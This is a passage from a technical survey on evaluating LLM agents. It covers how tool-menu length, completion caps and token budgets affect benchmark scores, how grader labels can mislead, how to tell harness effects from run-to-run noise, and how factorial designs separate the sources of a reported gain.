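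(101 − 472) / 3,024 = −12.3 points

It appeared in 34 of the 36 families. The evidence on encodings is weaker, because the loss from the compact format was no longer statistically clear in an exact test that treated the 12 underlying request types as the independent units. The workflow average combines large effects in opposite directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 30.6 points with the longer workflow, while HY4 Preview, which solved only 27.8% of the baseline tasks, gained 34.7.

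Earlier work had also found that long menus lower success, and attributed this to the difficulty of choosing among tools. *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested seven models with catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools. Success was 32.1% when the agent saw every tool and 85.7% when a filter showed only the next tool it needed. That filter left an average of 0.99 tools on the menu, so the agent had little left to choose, and the gain combines the effects of a shorter menu and a very strong hint. When a keyword search picked about five tools, success was 22.1%, lower than with the full menu.

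Choosing among tools does seem to matter in some settings. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) adjusted menu length to each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices get much worse beyond 30 to 50 tools.

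However, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 showed no average drop in performance with 128 tools in ToolBottleneckBench. Newer models may be better at choosing from large menus, but the decoys were also unusually easy to rule out because the request named the right workspace, region and collection. Tools in real catalogues often overlap in ways that such details wouldn't resolve.

### Raising the completion cap

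The completion cap ended 1.6% of episodes with 8 tools and 13.6% with 128. Of the 411 episodes it ended with 128 tools, 391 stopped before the model had made any call. In the nine configurations whose providers reported reasoning tokens, the cap cut off 171 first responses to a 128-tool menu, and 120 of these contained only reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 95 of the 120, so the pattern may be less common in other models.

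Performance dropped more with the long menu in configurations that hit the token cap more often, with a correlation of −0.95. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because an episode that hits the cap always fails. Xu and colleagues therefore tested the cap directly by running the six configurations with the most truncation, plus two controls, at caps of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens over the same period.

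| Configuration | Cut off with 128 tools, low cap | Cut off with 128 tools, high cap | Menu effect, low cap | Menu effect, high cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 69.8% | 1.4% | −61.8 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9% | 0.0% | −62.8 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 51.4% | 0.0% | −46.5 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37.5% | 0.0% | −35.1 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 31.9% | 0.0% | −29.5 | +0.7 |
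| Qwen3.8 Flash | 30.6% | 0.0% | −26.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (control) | 4.5% | 0.0% | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna (control) | 0.0% | 0.0% | −3.1 | −2.1 |

Raising the cap cut the average loss for the first six from 43.7 points to 2.7, removing about 94% of the menu effect, while the controls hardly changed. Running both caps over the same period mattered because, at the low cap, all six lost between 5 and 12 points more than in the main runs, even with the same settings. Comparing the new high-cap runs with the old low-cap ones would have mixed that shift with the effect of the cap.

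A smaller increase in the cap would have been misleading. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues raised it only fourfold, to 4,096 tokens, for two of these configurations. The average menu loss fell only from 23.6 points to 21.3, but the new cap was still cutting off between a fifth and a quarter of the episodes with the long menu. An evaluator who looked only at the score might have wrongly concluded that the cap wasn't to blame. The effect of a limit becomes clear only once the new setting stops cutting episodes off, so an evaluator has to check the truncation rate as well as the score.

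The same problem occurs without any tools. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems under a range of completion caps, keeping the weights, prompts and scoring the same. Accuracy was 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token cap cut off 59.2% of the answers. Verma advises evaluators to raise the cap on a separate set of problems until truncation is close to zero, and to publish the truncation rate with every score.

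The cap doesn't explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the long menu in the main runs, although only 0.7% of its episodes there hit the cap.

The harness also helped the agents in these runs by removing the decoys from the 128-tool menu after the agent's first call to a needed tool. It could identify the decoys only by using the answer key. When Xu and colleagues left the full menu in place throughout, the average loss grew from 12.3 points to 17.5. GPT-5.6 Luna went from a gain of 2.8 points to a loss of 16.7, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from a loss of 2.1 to a loss of 11.1. Neither had hit the cap in the main runs. These figures rest on only 72 pairs per configuration, but they suggest a second source of loss that builds up after the first call.

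The cap experiment can't explain that loss because it used only the shrinking menu. The agent may call decoys by mistake in later steps. The token budget is a less likely explanation, since the agent read about 38,000 tokens per episode on average with the full menu, far below the limit of 128,000. For now, the finding that truncation causes most of the menu effect applies only to a harness that removes the decoys early.

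### What the failure labels hid

The benchmark's grader marked 20,408 episodes across several experiments, and 3,725 of them failed. They ended as follows:

| How the failed episode ended | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the token budget or call limit | 1,863 | 50.0% |
| Reached the completion cap | 1,068 | 28.7% |
| Stopped early because success was out of reach | 477 | 12.8% |
| Reached a wrong conclusion | 204 | 5.5% |
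| Broke another rule | 113 | 3.0% |

The grader labeled 849 of these failures "selection", which suggests that the agent picked the wrong tool. But none of those agents had made a call, and 838 had hit the completion cap. An agent that stops before its first call meets the grader's first condition, because the needed tools were available, but fails the second. The grader then records "selection" without checking whether the response was truncated. Developers who trusted the label might have spent time rewriting tool descriptions.

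The opposite error occurs too. Half of the failed episodes exceeded the token or call limit, but none has the label "budget" because each had missed an earlier condition. In the episodes without calls, as in those that Wang and Sang traced to a mismatched parser, only the raw responses show what the model did.

The first three rows of the table together show that 91.5% of failures ended at a limit of the harness. A set of very long tasks accounted for 896 failures, nearly all from exceeding the token budget, but the share is at least 88.8% even without them.

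The 91.5% figure classifies episodes by how they ended, not by what went wrong in them. An agent with only two spare calls will soon run out if it misreads a record or repeats a search. It then counts among the 91.5%, although a higher limit might only have let it continue without making progress. Xu and colleagues raised only the completion cap, so the causal evidence doesn't cover the other limits.

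They also tested whether the failure record could reveal what had made a task harder. They found 127 cases in which an agent solved the baseline version and failed exactly one of three harder versions, with a longer menu, a longer workflow or a different encoding. A simple lookup table then guessed the cause from the failure record. It identified 88.5% of the menu cases, 50.0% of the workflow cases and 8.3% of the encoding cases, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the three, is

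(88.5 + 50.0 + 8.3) / 3 = 48.9%

Always guessing "menu" would score 33.3%. A table that used only the number of tool calls scored 54.8%, though the difference is small enough to be chance. With only 12 encoding cases, the test provides little evidence about that cause. It still gives developers reason to doubt that they can work out what to fix from a first-failure label.

### Where thirty calls run out of tokens

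The very long tasks hide the same facts behind a chain of records, each of which gives only the connector and the search query for the next one. With this change, Xu and colleagues could lengthen a task without making any single step harder. They ran 20 configurations on four families at each length:

| Minimum number of calls | Success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 85.0% |
| 30 | 0.0% |

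The fall to zero might look like a limit on how far agents can plan or how much they can remember. But 69 of the 80 longest episodes exceeded the 128,000-token budget, and no agent completed more than 23 calls. The median episode had used 132,392 tokens after 20 calls, or about 6,600 per call. Even at that constant rate, 30 calls would need

30 × 132,392 / 20 ≈ 199,000 tokens

and the true figure is higher, because the history grows with every step. An agent working this way could not have passed, however well it chose its calls. Success at 14 calls was still 85%, so some agents would probably have finished with a larger budget, but nobody has tested this. The result locates the point where the budget runs out and leaves the agents' ability at 30 calls unknown.

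### Which repairs helped

Xu and colleagues tried five repairs, each aimed at one source of difficulty. For every repair they calculated three quantities, all in points of success:

L = (easy version) − (hard version), both without the repair

Γ = gain from the repair on the hard version

Σ = Γ − gain from the repair on the easy version

L is the loss to be repaired, and Σ measures whether the repair helps more where the difficulty is present. A repair passed if all three quantities were reliably above zero. The controller was also tested against a repair meant for a different problem.

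| Repair | L | Γ | Σ | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search of the catalogue | 79.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 | Yes |
| Menu that drops the decoys after the first needed call | 17.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Prompt that tells the agent to check each step | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Prompt that explains the encodings | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |
| Controller that makes the calls itself | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.1 | Yes |

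The longer workflow and the linked encoding caused no clear loss in performance on the versions where Xu and colleagues tested the two prompts, so the prompts had almost nothing to repair and little chance of passing. Their failure doesn't show that prompts are useless against difficulties that do lower performance.

A repair can also pass without addressing the particular difficulty. For example, a hypothetical repair might rescue half of all failures, whatever their cause. If success is 80% on the easy version and 40% on the hard one, the repair raises them to 90% and 70%. L is then 40, Γ is 30 and Σ is 20, so the repair passes.

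The shrinking menu recovered less than a third of the loss it was meant to reverse. One likely reason is that the menu narrows only after a successful first step, while agents that hit the completion cap usually do so before making any call. Some products use related methods that act earlier. For example, Anthropic offers a search tool that loads tool definitions only when the model searches for them. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, the search tool raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

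Xu and colleagues also compared each repair with the simpler remedy of keeping the harness and switching models. Only the better catalogue search and the controller raised success by more than every possible switch, and in both cases the reason lies outside the model.

The basic search program compares words. With 2,048 tools in the catalogue, its shortlist included all the needed tools in only 19.4% of cases. A better program, which first picks a connector, such as email or files, and then ranks that connector's tools, raised the figure to 77.8%. An agent can't call a tool that isn't on its shortlist. The search runs before the model and doesn't depend on which model is used, so every configuration was missing the same tools. When both programs had found all the needed tools, the better one gave better results for only one of the 21 configurations.

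The controller is an ordinary program that reads the pointer in each record and makes the next call. On new 30-call tasks, it raised success from 0% to 96.6% and cut average token use from 130,468 to 21,159. The model made an average of 1.2 of the 29.9 calls per episode, and the controller made the rest. This improved success more than any switch of model, since all the models had scored zero on these tasks under the same budget. The controller could replace the model's calls only because each record stated the next step. A chain that required judgement between calls would still need the model.

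When a model fails despite having the needed tools and enough budget, switching models may be the better remedy. In a pilot with two configurations, 65 of 192 first attempts failed. Unchanged retries succeeded on 16 of them, retries with a completion cap of 4,096 tokens on 27, and retries with a combination of repairs on 43. Switching to GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 64. Xu and colleagues had picked Luna for its high baseline score and used families they had already inspected, so a developer choosing a replacement without such information should expect a smaller improvement.

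### How far the results carry

Comparisons between the 21 configurations are limited because the same settings allowed different amounts of reasoning. All had a nominal cap of 1,024 tokens, but some providers count reasoning against it and others may not, and nearly all configurations ran at the provider's default level of reasoning. A configuration's score therefore depends partly on how its provider counts tokens, which doesn't matter to a buyer who can raise the cap. The matched comparisons within a configuration avoid this problem because the provider is the same on both sides.

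Each configuration also ran each core combination only once. When Xu and colleagues ran a subset three times, the outcome changed between runs in 12.1% of conditions. This variation has little effect on the average menu effect, which uses thousands of pairs. But the effect for a single configuration uses 144 pairs, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that they differ.

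The study's tasks are synthetic, with exact answers and no partial credit. To see whether the menu effect appears elsewhere, Xu and colleagues ran 12 configurations on 32 scenarios from ToolSandbox, a simulated phone built by Lu and colleagues. Showing all of its tools instead of each scenario's own selection clearly increased token use, by about 17,000 per episode. Full success changed by −2.9 points, but the interval, from −7.0 to 0.5, includes zero, so the loss is uncertain. ToolSandbox has only 34 tools, so this was a much milder test than a menu of 128.

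Across the five configurations that Xu and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was −0.8, so configurations that did better on ToolBottleneckBench tended to do worse on ToolSandbox. But five is a very small sample. Two unrelated rankings of five items would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower about once in 15 times (8 of the 120 possible orderings).

The limits might also be responsible. One of the five, Qwen3.7 Flash, hit the completion cap in 45.8% of its long-menu episodes, which would lower its rank on ToolBottleneckBench regardless of its skill with tools. Rerunning all five with the higher cap would test that explanation. Without such a test, the benchmark is poor evidence for choosing an agent, though it is good evidence of how menus and caps affect scores.

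## Telling an effect from run-to-run noise

An agent in an offline sandbox can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, with the same model, tools, prompt and limits. An evaluator therefore has to know how much the score varies between runs of the same setup before crediting a higher score to a new tool or harness.

### Why identical runs differ

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists three sources of randomness in agent tests: sampling inside the model, the behaviour of outside services, and scoring. An offline sandbox removes the outside services, and a fixed program can do the scoring, but sampling remains. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

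Runs can differ even at temperature zero because computers round their arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks.

When one token differs between runs, the agent builds on it for the rest of the episode. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same task, which was to make Paginator, a class in the web framework Django, work in ordinary Python loops. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In one run, the agent searched a single file, later put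 the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which an evaluator might do to make runs more repeatable, didn't reduce the variation for any model, and in one harness it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

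Much of the variation comes from tasks that an agent solves only sometimes. In the harness it was trained in, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

### Flips and paired comparisons

A *flip* is a task whose outcome differs between two runs, and the *flip rate* is the share of tasks that flip. In this invented example, one model attempts the same ten tasks in two harnesses:

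| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Harness B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

Harness A solves eight of ten tasks and harness B solves four, a difference of 40 points. Only A solves five of the tasks and only B solves one, so six tasks flip and the flip rate is 60%.

A paired comparison looks at the results task by task, so a task that is easy or hard for both harnesses can't favour either. McNemar's test goes further and uses only the flips. If the harnesses were equally good, each flip would be like a coin toss. With *d* flips, of which the smaller group has *m*, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

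p = 2 · [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, m)] / 2ᵈ

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *d*, and p is capped at 1. Here d is 6 and m is 1, so

p = 2 · (1 + 6) / 64 ≈ 0.22

Equally good harnesses would produce a split this uneven about 22% of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%, so even a 40-point lead on ten tasks is weak evidence.

Liu and Han provide a real case. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 391 tasks in Anthropic's harness Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code solved 11 tasks that mini-SWE-agent missed, and missed 3 that mini-SWE-agent solved. The difference is 8/391, or 2.0 points, and

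p = 2 · (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.057

This narrowly misses the threshold. It was also one of three harness comparisons on those tasks, and correcting for that raises p to 0.17.

### How small a difference a test can detect

The *detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a test would find significant with a chosen probability, usually 80%. That probability is the test's *power*.

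A rerun's flip rate gives a good estimate of the detectable difference. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. When two configurations each attempt N tasks R times, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

SE = √((τ² + f/R) / N)

where *f* is the average rerun flip rate and τ measures how much the true effect varies between tasks. At the 5% threshold, the difference detectable with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. With 445 tasks, one run each, a flip rate of 13% and the same effect on every task, that is about 4.8 points. Four runs of each configuration would bring it down to about 2.4. If the effect varies between tasks, reruns don't shrink the τ² term, and the evaluator needs more tasks.

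With few tasks, this approximation is too optimistic. McNemar's test can't reach significance with fewer than six flips, because even a 5–0 split gives p = 0.0625. At the rates Liu and Han measured, two runs on 45 tasks produce about six flips. By their exact calculation, the test detects a 13-point difference on 45 tasks about half the time, and at that flip rate it can't reach 80% power for a difference of any size. With 445 tasks, it reaches 80% power for a difference of about 5 points.

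Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At their median standard deviation, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points from one run, so some of those gains are probably noise. These run counts account only for variation between runs on the same tasks, so they don't show whether an improvement would hold on different tasks.

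### Reruns beside harness swaps

Liu and Han used reruns as a control for comparing harnesses. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three coding harnesses that people use in practice. Claude Code and OpenCode have file tools, long system prompts and automatic summaries of old history, but mini-SWE-agent is minimal and has none of these. All runs were offline because agents with web access had fetched published fixes.

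All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, those that annotators expected to take more than an hour. The table gives the number solved in each run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
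| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each led on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the lead on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 in the second. The harnesses' averages over the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points, and the interval for every difference included zero.

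On these 45 tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a model swap. Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses are equally good, because random flips could mask a small effect that always favors the same harness. Liu and Han therefore checked whether the same harness won a task in both runs. For the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five cases and the winner changed in seven, which is about what chance would produce. The sets of files that agents edited were also about as similar after a harness swap as after a rerun, and less similar after a model swap.

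Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks, of which 445 could usually be scored. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. A 5-point limit for a single model still doesn't rule out many of the gains that companies advertise. Liu and Han mention one vendor that claims a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code with its own model.

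A single run can be misleading even with 445 tasks. When mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their scores differed by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 points in the second. The second difference was significant even after correction, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Effects that depend on the model

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, more than chance would easily produce. This is probably because OpenCode capped each response at 32,000 tokens and didn't prompt the model to continue after a cutoff. These cutoffs ended 34 episodes, 33 of which failed. Claude Code's cap cut off responses in 52 episodes, but the harness prompted the model to continue, and only one episode ended there. When OpenCode's cap was raised about fourfold on 73 affected tasks, successes rose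 from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits this explanation but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

Liu and Han also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. They tested it on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed in the original run, usually after a cut-off response. OpenCode solved 63.4% of them on average with the new prompt, but it also solved 58.5% when rerun without it. Most of the apparent gain came from choosing tasks that OpenCode had failed once, because many of those failures were bad luck. The remaining difference of about five points could also be chance.

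With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This lead is weaker evidence than the deficit because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set, and the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Still, OpenCode's differences from the other harnesses varied between models by more than chance would predict, so a harness result from one model poorly predicts the result for another.

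The harnesses differed more in cost than in success, though this too depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much per episode as the cheapest in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the harnesses' costs were within 8% of each other.

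Part of a harness's token use is the text it sends at every step before any history, which was about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A harness with a shorter prompt can still use more tokens if it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest prompt but used the most tokens because it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

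These differences affect scores when the token budget is tight. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. But when Liu and Han counted only successes that used at most about 7,900 output tokens, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%.

### Why other studies found larger gaps

Several studies report much larger harness effects. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested each combination of six harnesses and eight models once on 106 offline office, data and software tasks. Each harness's average score fell between 52.4 (OpenClaw) and 76.2 (NanoBot). The score includes a model judge's rating of how the agent worked, but task completion alone still differed by 21.6 points.

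Even without reruns, we can rule out run-to-run noise as the cause of a gap that large. Each average covers 848 episodes, so at a 13% flip rate the standard error of the difference between two harnesses would be only about 1.2 points. Differences in setup are a more plausible cause. Each harness started from its default configuration, with only the permissions and tools that the tasks required, and some defaults may have been poorly suited to the tasks. *Harness-Bench* compares whole harnesses, so it can't show which defaults mattered.

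Reruns matter more when the comparison covers only one model. If six equally good harnesses each ran once on the 106 tasks with a 13% flip rate, the best and worst would differ by about 6 points on average by chance. Yao and colleagues report that scores varied less between harnesses for stronger models. They suggest that these models are more tolerant of differences in prompts and tools. Without reruns, it is unclear how much of the variation came from the harnesses.

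The adapter, the code that links a harness to a benchmark, can affect scores more than either the harness or the benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 software repairs, using two adapters. The minimal adapter prompted the model to write its changes as a patch in its final message. The full adapter had the agent edit the files, then collected the changes. OpenClaw scored 19.1% with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

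Zheng and colleagues also compared five harnesses through full adapters, with the same task prompt and time limit. The best and worst were 12.5 points apart with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash. Both gaps are much larger than rerun noise on 350 tasks. Part of each gap could come from adapters that suited some harnesses better than others, but a fixed advantage like that wouldn't explain why the gap was more than twice as large with Qwen.

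GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) had five models attempt each question three times in three harnesses: a ReAct loop, a version with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that plans first and then acts. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles.

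The harnesses behind that gap also differed in their tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser where the two planning harnesses had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. In addition, a fault in Anthropic's interface ended many Claude attempts, mostly in the planning harnesses. Leaving those attempts out gives the 28-point gap, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. Leaving them out could exaggerate the gap if the fault was more common on harder questions.

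The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so a difference in tools can't explain a gap between them. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% when it planned first, clearly below its scores in the other two harnesses. Planning first therefore helped one model and hurt the other. Starace also rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses affected all models equally, however the errors were counted (p < 0.0001), although this test included the ReAct loop, which had different tools.

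The size of a harness effect also depends on which harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues, who found larger effects from harnesses than from models, compared a deliberately bare harness with versions that added retries and self-checking. Liu and Han compared finished products, whose developers have had time to fix the most damaging faults. A large effect in the first study is compatible with a small one in the second, because adding basic features to a weak harness should help more than switching between mature ones.

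*MedicalHarness* ran five models in five harnesses three times each on 107 medical tasks and divided the variation in scores among its sources. On average, the model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the particular pairing of model and harness for another 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. Of 20 comparisons between the best harness and the runner-up, only two had a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero, and both were for Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B.

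The harnesses differed most in how often the agent delivered an answer. On the two groups of tasks that require a written answer, this rate varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On questions the agent answered under every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. An evaluator who sees a large gap between harnesses should check for unfinished episodes before concluding that one harness helps the model reason better.

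## Separating the causes of a reported gain

A gain that is too large to be noise can still have several causes, because companies often release a new model together with new tools and larger limits. To separate them, an evaluator has to run some of the combinations of model, tools and limits that the announcement leaves out.

### An invented gain of 20 points

In this invented example, a company's old system solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks and its new system solves 60%. The old system is the old model with no search tool and a limit of 20 steps. The new system is the new model with a search tool and 60 steps. An evaluator runs all eight combinations of model, tool and limit:

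| | No tool, 20 steps | No tool, 60 steps | Tool, 20 steps | Tool, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 42% | 44% | 54% |
| New model | 43% | 46% | 48% | 60% |
| Gain from the new model (points) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The new model adds 3 points under the old conditions and 6 under the new ones, so most of the 20-point gain comes from the tool and the larger budget.

The tool and the budget also make each other more useful. With the old model, the tool adds 4 points at 20 steps and 12 at 60, perhaps because the agent needs extra steps to read and check what it finds. The difference between these two effects is the *interaction* of tool and budget:

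(54 − 42) − (44 − 40) = 8 points

These 8 points appear only when both changes are in place, so the effects of changing one condition at a time don't add up to the gain. Adding the new model, tool and budget separately to the old system raises the score by 3, 4 and 2 points, a total of 9. Removing each one separately from the new system lowers the score by 6, 14 and 12 points, a total of 32. An ablation table that shows the effect of removing one component at a time from a finished system uses the second method, so it counts the 8 points under both the tool and the budget.

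One way to get shares that add up to the total gain is to make the three changes one after another, in every possible order, and average each change's effect across the orders. These averages are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who used them to divide the proceeds of cooperation.

| Order of changes | Model | Tool | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tool, budget | 3 | 5 | 12 |
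| Model, budget, tool | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Tool, model, budget | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Tool, budget, model | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Budget, model, tool | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Budget, tool, model | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 4.3 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

The averages add up to 20, apart from rounding, because they split each interaction equally among the conditions involved. The equal split is a convention. The data show that 8 points require both the tool and the budget, but they don't establish that 4 points should be credited to each.

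The choice of tasks can also add to the gain. If the company reports the new system's score on an easier subset, where it gets 66%, the reported gain grows to 26 points, 6 of which come from the change of tasks. A fair comparison would run the old system on that subset too. If the old system scored 49% there, the gain would be 17 points.

### Choosing which combinations to run

An experiment that runs every combination of the chosen settings is a *full factorial design*. With N tasks, R runs of each combination, and L₁ to Lₖ settings for the *k* conditions, it needs

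episodes = N · R · L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₖ

With 500 tasks and four runs, the example takes 16,000 episodes. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 episodes for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the example would cost about $29,000. Using two prompt formats and two task sets of the same size would quadruple the cost.

A full design is efficient because every episode contributes to every comparison. Suppose each combination runs once on 500 tasks and 13% of outcomes change on a rerun. The standard error is 1.6 points for a comparison of two combinations, but 0.8 points for the new model's average effect over all eight. Interactions are harder to measure. The 8-point interaction has a standard error of 2.3 points, so one run of each combination is enough to detect it. The same interaction is 9 points with the new model, and confirming that 1-point difference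 between the models would take about 80 runs of every combination.

A *partial factorial design* saves money by running only some of the combinations. In the example, an evaluator might run four of the eight, chosen so that every setting appears twice:

| Combination | Score |
|---|---|
| Old model, no tool, 60 steps | 42% |
| Old model, tool, 20 steps | 44% |
| New model, no tool, 20 steps | 43% |
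| New model, tool, 60 steps | 60% |

The estimated effect of the model is

(43 + 60)/2 − (42 + 44)/2 = 8.5 points

although its average effect in the full table is 4.25. The other four combinations give an estimate of exactly zero. In the first set, only the new model ever has both the tool and the larger budget, so it gets the credit for their interaction. In the other set, the old model does. This kind of design is safe only if the evaluator has good reason to expect small interactions, which is rarely the case for tools and budgets.

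A few well-chosen combinations are enough to answer a narrower question. A company that has published only the 40% and 60% scores could also test the old model with the tool and 60 steps. The resulting score of 54% would show that 14 of the 20 points were available without the new model.

### Why saved episodes can't fill the gaps

Some combinations need no new runs. If agents don't know their step limit, an evaluator can cut 60-step episodes off at step 20, much as the AI Security Institute did with tokens. An evaluator can't test a change of model in the same way, by inserting another model's saved outputs into the record of an episode from some step onward. A different action gets a different response from the environment, so the rest of the old record would describe events that wouldn't have happened.

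Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly saved episodes become useless. Two Qwen models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, each worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Gonuguntla then went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through each episode and rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded commands. In half of the live continuations from these points, the other model took over, and in the rest the same model continued as a control. During rebuilding, 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same exit code as in the original episode.

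These are the results from the 30% point. A saved step counts as valid if it comes before the first action that differs from the record.

| Continuation | First action differed | Saved steps still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Large model replaces small | 73.9% | 3.2% |
| Small model continues (control) | 35.2% | 27.3% |
| Small model replaces large | 76.7% | 8.0% |
| Large model continues (control) | 5.6% | 73.8% |

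After a change of model, at least 92% of the remaining record was invalid. Most of the small model's record was also invalid when the same model continued at temperature zero, so on some serving software a saved episode can't replace a rerun even if the model hasn't changed.

Gonuguntla also tested a simple replay method that uses the second model's own saved attempt at the task to predict the outcome of switching to that model. Its predictions matched the live results at least 96.6% of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. It missed all three successes that followed a switch and wrongly predicted two others, so always predicting failure would have produced two fewer errors.

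The three successes came from only two tasks, and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. The study therefore shows clearly that the saved steps are wrong, but gives only weak evidence about how large replay's errors would be for stronger agents. In a factorial design, the missing combinations usually differ from the recorded runs starting at the first step, so there may be no valid part of the record to reuse. Episodes without a search tool also contain no search results to replay.

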